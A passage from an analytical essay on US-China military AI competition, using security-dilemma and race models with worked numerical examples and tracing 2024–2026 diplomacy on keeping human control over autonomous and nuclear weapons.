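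The fears do not always multiply, and in a simple model they have no effect until they pass a threshold. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, striking alone 0.5 and being struck −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, both do better by waiting, and each can see that the other does too. If it rises above 0.5 on either side, the other does better by striking. Both can work this out, so both attack.

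Fear can compound when people react by degrees. A frightened homeowner becomes slightly more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar, who becomes slightly more likely to shoot too. Schelling showed that a calm and rational government can behave the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. An operator determined not to miss an enemy bomber will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. When the danger seems to grow, it is sensible to require less evidence before reacting, but this makes a reaction to a false alarm more likely. That increases the danger to the other side, which adjusts its own system in turn. Each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, but both would be safer with less sensitive systems.

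The two sides could agree to make their warning systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that neither could check that the other had done so. Sensitivity depends largely on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which nobody can tell by inspecting the radar. Limits on autonomous weapons are similarly hard to verify because they depend on software and orders. Schelling thought the richer side might benefit from paying for a better warning system for the other.

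His argument applies only partly to autonomous weapons. A surprise attack can destroy the other side's ability to respond, but fielding a new weapon in peacetime usually leaves the rival time to reply. The pressure to field a weapon first should therefore be weaker than the pressure to attack first. The pressure to act first would be much stronger in a crisis, when both sides might have to decide within hours whether to switch on an autonomous mode.

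### From one side's hedge to fielding on both

The Pentagon's new targeting manual shows how a spiral could start. It says only that the United States "may" need completely autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's wider plans were less cautious. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, says the Pentagon announced that day that it would field new AI tools for targeting and battle management. The Pentagon's chief AI officer described "an interoperable network of AI agents" and said that human judgment would stay at the center of every targeting decision.

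Rivals often learn of such things secondhand. On June 26, the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, published *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report. It kept the manual's statement that humans initiate actions today, but left out the Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The manual refers only to "adopting" completely autonomous systems, but in the Chinese version the military may have to start using them (开始使用). Other changes made the manual sound stricter. For example, it describes AI acting with "human monitoring", which Sputnik changed to human control. Chinese intelligence officers presumably have better sources than Sputnik, but the Pentagon has not published the manual, so they may also be working from fragments.

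Next, a Chinese analyst has to decide whether to believe the American assurance. If the analyst trusts it and it is false, Chinese forces may face weapons they have not prepared for. If the analyst distrusts it and it is true, China seems to lose only the money it spends on preparing. Jervis warned about this calculation, which leaves out how the other side will react to the preparations. The Chinese scholars who urged Beijing in 2025 to get much better at intelligentized war had already concluded that it was safer to prepare.

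American analysts can then read China in the same way. A warehouse full of finished autonomous weapons would not contradict China's 2018 proposal, but that is unlikely to reassure an American officer looking at photographs of it. Governments also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, as Just Security pointed out, so each side may think the other has crossed a line that the other draws elsewhere. The Pentagon's phrase "may require" now looks like foresight, and the United States fields weapons with autonomous modes. China does the same, and each government now believes, perhaps sincerely, that the other moved first.

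There is good evidence for the early steps in this chain, and much less for the later ones. Documents from both sides show hedging and worst-case readings of the other's intentions, but there is no public proof that either country fielded an autonomous weapon because the other did. Chinese scholars were writing about intelligentized war years before the Pentagon revised its manual, and the Chinese military has also drawn lessons from the war in Iran. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of Paul Scharre, an American analyst, that military AI competition is not an arms race in the usual sense and looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted like missiles, and spending on its military uses is growing far more slowly than spending does in an arms race.

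*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also argues that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that it matters whether the two sides are reacting to each other or modernising in parallel. If China would have built the same weapons whatever the Pentagon did, American restraint would not have prevented the buildup.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the chain to nuclear weapons. A race could speed up the automation of war and leave less time to decide in a crisis, which could lead a state to let AI make launch decisions. According to the paper, it is doubtful that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to do this, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a state that builds a large lead to deter its rival from letting AI make launch decisions may give that rival a reason to do it.

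### "Win the race but lose security"

Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, presents a Chinese version of the argument in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. Senior American officers have tried to signal restraint, and China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but neither side wants to look weak. When one side deploys something new, the other feels pressure and spends as much or more to catch up. Qi fears both could "win the race but lose security".

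Qi thinks this is worse than a security dilemma because both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo to their advantage. Jervis, by contrast, began with states that would all be happy with the status quo but still end up in conflict. He also counted the gains from exploiting a trusting rival among the things that make cooperation harder. In his terms, Qi is saying that the rivalry is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a Stag Hunt.

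If that is right, it weakens some of Qi's own proposals, such as crisis hotlines and limited sharing of testing practices. These can reassure a state that arms out of fear but do less to dissuade one that arms for gain. Qi partly admits this, writing that recognising shared risks will not be enough to end the cycle of suspicion. The proposals still make sense for accidents, which two ambitious governments can both want to avoid.

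The nuclear case worries Qi most. AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, and might tempt it to destroy them. The weaker side, unsure its weapons would survive, could feel it must use them or lose them. This is Schelling's problem again, and it could arise even if neither government put a machine in charge of launch decisions.

### A worked example

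An example with invented numbers shows what these arguments depend on. Two states each decide whether to observe a limit or cross it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state, and the other has the same preferences.

| | Rival holds | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Cross | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival crosses. Holding is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and crossing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/3. Both states like mutual restraint best, as in the Stag Hunt, but a state that sees a 40 percent chance of a breach will cross, and so will a rival with the same fear.

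If crossing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, crossing is worth 5 − 3*p* on average, which is always more than the 4 − 4*p* from holding. The state would cross even if it were certain that its rival would hold, so better intelligence about the rival cannot stop it from crossing. Only a change in the payoffs can, such as a penalty for crossing or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

Much of the dispute over preparing for a breach is about which of these payoffs is right. People who think an unsupervised weapon would win the first day of a war put the payoff close to 5. People who think it would mostly add accidents, and that the rival would soon copy it, put it close to 3 or lower. The two groups can agree about China's intentions and still recommend opposite policies.

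Researchers who study the race to build superintelligent AI disagree in a similar way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a country that pauses to improve safety loses ground to one that does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Countries gain little by taking risks to win if *W* is small, but losing is almost as bad as a disaster if *W* is close to 1.

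Other papers show how much the answer depends on one or two entries in the table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lowers the expected benefit of racing against an opponent that is not racing, partly because rapid AI progress would make it harder for anyone to stay in control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a bias in the other direction. Its model assumes that states would find being overpowered by a rival as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI, although they would probably prefer to be conquered by humans. Correcting this would make racing somewhat more tempting in some cases. These payoffs cannot be applied directly to autonomous weapons, because a lead in drones is worth far less than a lead in superintelligence and a drone accident is much less likely to destroy everyone.

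Preparation can change the payoffs. Suppose a state builds strong supervised forces, so that holding while the rival crosses is worth 1 to it instead of 0. Holding is then its better choice as long as *p* is below 1/2. A value of 1.5 raises the threshold to 2/3. Such preparation makes restraint easier, as Jervis would expect of a state that can survive being cheated. It is the best answer to the claim that all hedging contributes to a spiral.

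Other preparations mainly raise the reward for crossing first, and so push the 3 towards 5. Stockpiling drones with autonomous modes switched off could do this. The same drones may also reduce the harm from a rival's breach, but the rival sees only the drones, not their purpose. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States stay at the cutting edge of military AI, negotiate confidence-building measures with China, and make it a priority to learn what China's military AI can do. These aims are compatible if the new American weapons mostly protect against exploitation, but weapons that mostly reward moving first will make the negotiations harder.

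### What a false alarm costs

The example can also include intelligence, with crossing alone again worth 3. A state initially thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its rival has crossed, which is below 1/3, so it holds. Its intelligence service raises an alarm 90 percent of the time when the rival has crossed and 20 percent of the time when it has not.

The chance of a true alarm is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a false one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has crossed the red line is 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53. This is well above 1/3, so the state crosses too, although almost half of such alarms are false.

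Suppose both states are keeping to the limit, and each watches the other with an intelligence service like this one, which has a 0.8 chance of avoiding a false alarm. If the services' mistakes are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. So more than a third of the time, at least one state breaks the limit by mistake, even though both prefer restraint. Cutting each service's false alarm rate to 0.05 raises the chance that both avoid one from 0.64 to 0.90, even if they detect no more breaches than before.

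Somewhat unreliable intelligence can do more harm here than very unreliable intelligence, because it is often wrong but still good enough to be believed. If the false alarm rate were above 0.45, an alarm would leave the estimate below 1/3, and a rational state would ignore it.

A rival's bad intelligence is dangerous too. Suppose the rival has a 0.2 chance of crossing by choice and, if it doesn't, a 0.2 chance of crossing because of a false alarm. The total chance that it crosses is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. This is above 1/3, so a state with no intelligence of its own would do better to cross at once. If the rival's false alarm rate were 0.05, the total would be 0.24, and the state would hold. This is one reason Schelling thought it could be worth paying for the other side's warning system.

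States acting alone will put less effort into avoiding false alarms than they would if they chose together. Against a rival with a 0.2 chance of crossing the red line, the unreliable intelligence service still raises a state's average payoff from 3.2 to 3.4, because it usually catches a real breach. But a state that crosses because of a false alarm leaves a rival that kept its word with 0 instead of 4, and has no reason to count that loss.

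Intelligence can also restrain a suspicious state. A state that began with an estimate of 0.4 would cross the red line if it gathered no intelligence. If it gathered intelligence and its service raised no alarm, its estimate would fall to about 0.08 and it would not cross.

The example overstates the danger in some ways because its states can only hold or cross. A real government could also check again, ask the other side for an explanation, or prepare its forces without fielding anything forbidden. The numbers are invented too, and the example doesn't show how well Washington and Beijing can actually see each other's military AI. But ignoring alarms is also dangerous. In the example, a state that ignores every alarm gets 0 whenever the rival really has crossed. Jervis noted that many British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances and treated him as though he could be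 satisfied, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

In the example, fewer false alarms always help two states that would rather not breach the red line. But formal models of technology races show that other kinds of information can make things worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a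 disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, capabilities vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is about 33%, and if both know everything, it is about 42%. With full knowledge, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams usually lose.

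Less hostile teams can be safer when they know more. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is about 0.67 if the teams know each other's capabilities and 0.78 if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, but a military is unlikely to know so little about itself.

The highest score may not always win, because research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption in a model of two states competing for a dangerous new military technology. Their model includes a variable for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. The outcome is pure luck when decisiveness is 0, and the leading state always wins when it is very high. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners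 helps a state win only when a small lead matters.

Decisiveness also determines whether hostile states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. They are safer in a less decisive race, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks, but in a highly decisive race it is safer if each knows only its own capability. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option above a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1, which is a tenth of what it could gain by dropping every precaution, wins about 65 percent of the time.

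Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War, when the United States raced partly because it overestimated Soviet missiles, and raced into space after Sputnik showed how advanced the Soviet Union was. They also found that the danger grows when the losing state runs risky tests too, since each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. This restraint depends on hostility staying moderate, which is hard to count on between Washington and Beijing.

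The models leave out much that matters for red lines. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states cannot choose what to reveal, spy on each other or make agreements, and that everyone knows how decisive the race is. They suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it does not think so itself. A slogan such as "speed wins" could therefore be dangerous even if it is false, because a Chinese planner who takes it literally may expect the Pentagon to skip safety testing and feel obliged to do the same.

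In both models the disaster is an accident that follows from cutting corners, and the information is about capability. A government worried about red lines mostly wants to know whether its rival is keeping to them. Evidence that it is would be reassuring, at least if the government would rather keep to them too, but learning that the rival's drones are nearly as good as its own could make the government hurry. So the warning about information applies most strongly to disclosing capabilities when the two sides are closely matched, hostile, and think a small lead would decide a war.

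Numbers, training and luck probably matter enough to keep decisiveness low for most drones, and in that case the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that openness is better, even about capabilities. A system that could find nuclear submarines might be different, and it could be wise to prove what such a system is not allowed to do while keeping secret how well it works. This is hard in practice, because an inspector who reads a drone's software to see whether it can attack without approval will also learn how well it recognises targets.

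## The argument that rivals can agree on limits

Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on a limit if each would rather both keep it than both drop it. The technology policy scholar David Edelman told Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the United States and China do not trust one another on AI and that their talks rest on "mutual interest". Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) makes the same case from the Chinese side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, used the idea as a heading in its advice on the September 2026 talks.

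The two governments have discussed AI, with long gaps, since May 2024. Most of their statements concern who makes a decision, not what either side builds, so crossing a red line here means using a system in a forbidden way.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments agreed that they needed formal talks on AI, and six months later officials held the first round in Geneva. The results were modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

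The delegations seem to have had different aims. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks.

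The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (July 2024) called it "highly implausible" that the two countries would sign a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop of nuclear command and control. Four months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting included almost the same sentence. The forecast was technically correct, because the leaders signed nothing, but it would have led most readers to expect less agreement than the two countries reached.

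The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, distinguishes that decision from other uses of AI in nuclear command and control. Software could therefore filter the warnings that reach a president without breaking the promise. Later accounts sometimes overstate the promise. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing consensus, evident in the Lima agreement, that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch, but Biden and Xi did not mention execution. Shanahan is a retired American general who knows the subject well, so people with less experience could easily make the same mistake.

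Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel ended with the change of American president in January 2025, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it. Nobody has withdrawn the Lima sentence.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China suggested AI as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not go into it and no talks followed, according to an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

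Talks on AI made more progress when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, at least in the Chinese account. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' readouts and finds that the American one was instead about aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, and two new boards for trade and investment.

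Both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu shows that they meant different things by it. In Washington the phrase usually suggests reducing the risk of war between rivals. In Beijing it also means that the United States should respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, and stop treating competition as the center of the relationship.

The US wording has since moved a little towards China's. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Its September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words that Xi uses. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left out "respect" and used "balance and reciprocity". These changes are small, but they show that two governments can share a phrase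 for half a year without settling what it means.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent led the American side of the new AI talks. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Americans also had concerns that were not about weapons of war. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, they worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to complain that Chinese companies were copying American models by training on their output.

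After the summit, the two governments published separate accounts. The White House said they had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for SI incidents. SI is the Trump administration's term for AI.

China's account also covered the dialogue and the incident channel. It added that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. The memorandum could matter more for military AI than the incident channel, because the militaries themselves would use it.

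Trump was less diplomatic with reporters, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he was not looking to open up American AI to China. None of this contradicts what he had agreed with Xi, since a government can take calls from a rival without slowing its own AI research.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

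Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Xinhua's report does not mention military AI, the incident channel or the military memorandum.

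The military pledge comes from an interview that Bessent gave CNBC the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Requiring human involvement in any decision would affect every missile defence battery, but requiring it only for launching major operations would change almost nothing, since governments do not start campaigns without somebody giving an order.

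No written statement released after the talks contains the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's account has some support from American diplomats at UN talks in Geneva, who said that the meetings between Trump and Xi had covered the need for human control over autonomous weapons, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing the Guardian. But that is also an American statement, and it describes a discussion, not an agreement. The leaders may have agreed in general terms that Bessent made sound firmer, or Beijing may have accepted the pledge but preferred not to publish it, and the public evidence does not show which.

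The G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15 may also contribute. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on December 5 that Trump said Xi would attend.

### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. As scholars, they are free to be more specific than their governments. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times described their proposals in detail.

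Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. The proposal would fill a gap in the American rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons. It also depends only on who starts the attack, not on how capable the software is.

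Jiang's red lines overlap with Sisson's. AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and health care should have protection too. He also wants the two militaries to have a hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate. The first country could call to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating. But Beijing might not answer in time.

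Jiang's most demanding proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He fears that without one, both governments will use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Defining terms has already been slow for the two research teams. Their parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms first appeared in August 2024, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). They added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. These experts had known each other for years, and their definitions were not binding. Officials who must defend each word to their own armed forces would probably need longer.

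Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China would find it easier to assign somebody to negotiate them, because its foreign ministry has put AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington divides responsibility for AI among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, and Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for the administration on it most often.

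### Building confidence without limiting weapons

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the American security scholar Lonergan (2026) classes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, and so may prevent a war that neither intended. Lonergan argues that people should not mistake them for arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or provide any means of enforcement or verification.

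During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Neither step slowed the arms race, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. Both were still useful because they reduced the risk of accidental war.

Lonergan's description helps explain why Trump could refuse to put on the brakes and accept an incident channel in the same week. Someone who rejects any limit that China might break gives up nothing by agreeing to exchange warnings. The channel also partly addresses the worry about spirals, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event will act on fewer false alarms. Like the hotlines Qi proposed, it would do less to stop a government that hoped to gain by crossing a red line.

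The Lima sentence fits less neatly. Biden and Xi made a promise about conduct, and a state that kept it would give up an option, though not an attractive one. The same is true of Bessent's pledge, if it exists. Both promises are closer to arms control than an exchange of information is, but they lack the definitions and checks of an arms control treaty.

### Voluntary declarations by larger groups

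Since 2023, many states have sought agreement on military AI through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) lists three nonbinding texts: the 2023 summit's call to action, the 2024 summit's blueprint for action, and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

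More than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the 2023 call to action in The Hague. About 60 endorsed the 2024 blueprint in Seoul, including the United States but not China. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 states signed, but neither the United States nor China did, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). More than 50 states had endorsed the American declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

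So the two governments moved closer in private while distancing themselves from multilateral texts. Trump's opposition to what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, a phrase he used in Shenzhen, partly explains the American shift. It also suggests that this administration finds a bilateral promise easier to make than a multilateral one, even when the wording is the same.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, treats human control as a norm that is still forming. Norms can form through practice as well as signed agreements, but practice can also weaken them. If armed forces get used to approving a machine's choices without reviewing them, states may still endorse human control in speeches but no longer practise it.

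### The case for binding law

Many states and campaigners consider voluntary promises too weak and want a treaty. They have tried to get one through the CCW, the UN weapons convention, whose members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already drafted "elements" for an instrument. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots asked governments to turn these within a year into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The organisations wanted rules in place before the weapons become established in military practice.

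Another good argument for law is that governments change. The Geneva channel between Washington and Beijing ended with the Biden administration, and the next president can drop any promise Trump has made to Xi. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon. Negotiating one would also require states to define terms that the United States and China have so far left undefined.

The conference ended on Saturday, November 21, a day late. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WFTV (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to start negotiating in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others would view it less favorably. Beatrice Fihn, who leads the advocacy group Lex International, said that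 states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

Russia resisted hardest. Diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation deliberately dragged out the discussion, while the American delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept. Activists were more inclined to blame both countries. The United States did not want a binding treaty either, and had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

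Several American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, also opposed new binding law. They preferred a voluntary agreement, and some delegates thought the existing laws of war were enough. More than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian's report, China, Ukraine and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to.

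On paper, China was more willing than the United States to accept binding limits on autonomous weapons. Beijing risked little by taking this position, because the CCW works by consensus. Any of its 128 members can block an agreement, and China could expect Russia to do so. China also defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a ban on them would constrain hardly anyone. Still, having publicly favoured a protocol, China would find it awkward to walk away if Washington tested its sincerity by agreeing to negotiate one, which no American administration has done.

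Campaigners could move the talks out of the CCW so that no single state could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still save many lives by making them harder to sell and more shameful to use. But it would change little for two great powers worried about each other unless both signed.

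### Reasons to expect agreement

The best reason for optimism is that some of the uses a limit would forbid are unattractive anyway. A government gains almost nothing by letting a machine decide on nuclear war as long as people can still give the order, so it has little reason to break a promise not to. As in the Stag Hunt, each state then needs only moderate confidence that the other will keep its word. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow this use of AI, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

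The two countries also share a fear of accidents. One Chinese expert, quoted in aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue*, warns that one side could misread the other's malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow topics where the two countries' interests overlap, such as exercises that simulate an AI accident. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) adds that neither military can assume its officers are immune to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. A lead in AI does not by itself protect a country from this kind of error. CNAS concludes that military AI is "the most tractable issue" the two governments could discuss, at a time when they agree on few others.

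Little ordinary nuclear arms control is under way to compete for their attention. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House hopes that concern about AI can also help reduce nuclear risk, since China takes part in AI talks as a leading power rather than as the smaller nuclear power.

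Perry World House argues that an agreement could last despite the common objection that AI changes too quickly, because the speed at which militaries adopt AI matters more, and they take years to absorb it into training, doctrine and routine. This is a good answer for most military AI, though not for a drone that already has an autonomous mode. The institute also notes that much AI testing practice is already public because companies developed it, so negotiators could refer to it without exposing secret programmes.

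One reason for less optimism is that Washington and Beijing have agreed most clearly about nuclear launch, where neither wants to break the limit anyway, and least clearly about conventional weapons that choose their own targets, where some people on both sides expect a real advantage. Bessent's pledge would be the first between them to cover conventional forces, and it is the only one without a published text.

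### Do vague words commit anyone?

Many critics think the statements are too vague to count as limits. A fair test is whether anyone could describe an act that would plainly break them.

The Lima sentence passes the test because a state would clearly violate it by letting a computer decide to launch a nuclear missile with nobody able to refuse. There would still be disputes about less clear cases, such as a president who has four minutes to decide and sees only what software has selected.

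The Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, does much worse. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The pledge might allow an officer to order a thousand drones into an area and let them choose all the targets, because a human was involved. It might also allow the future the Pentagon describes in its targeting manual, in which AI initiates attacks and people monitor them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

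The term "human control" is not much clearer, and its ambiguity is partly deliberate. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found a "strategic use of ambiguity" in Chinese official, military and academic writing that balances international cooperation against national security. They also found that Chinese writers mean human control led by the Communist Party. An army could meet that standard by ensuring that its machines obey the Party, whether or not anybody approves each strike. American policy also uses a loose phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argues that most proposals for governing AI in war rest on such vague phrases, and that policymakers need a clear classification of the kinds and purposes of human involvement, PRIO reports.

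If the two sides interpret an agreed phrase differently, the agreement can also do harm. Each side may mistake the other's ordinary practice for a breach, which would add to the suspicion the agreement was meant to prevent.

Defenders of vague statements also have a reasonable case. Governments often agree on a principle first and argue about its meaning later, and they might never start if they had to define every term in advance. A principle also gives officials inside each government something to cite. The Senate committee's defense bill would write a version of the nuclear limit into American law, which would bind the Pentagon whatever Xi meant in Lima. Negotiators can also narrow a phrase in stages. The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that the two countries look more closely at what "the loop" includes, which would let them agree on some steps, such as the final order to fire, and leave others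 open.

This defence works when somebody later defines the statement. The Lima sentence is two years old, and the two governments have not publicly extended it from the decision to launch to the warning systems that inform that decision. The Shenzhen pledge is only weeks old, so it is too early to call it a failure, but only one side has reported it, which makes it hard to rely on in a crisis.

### Where the three positions part

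Someone who wants no binding limits, someone who fears a spiral and someone who wants an agreement could all prefer the same outcome, in which neither country hands its weapons over to machines. They recommend different policies largely because they answer four factual questions differently:

- What can Washington and Beijing learn about each other's military AI? The less they can learn, the stronger the case for assuming the worst, and the more often that assumption will be wrong.
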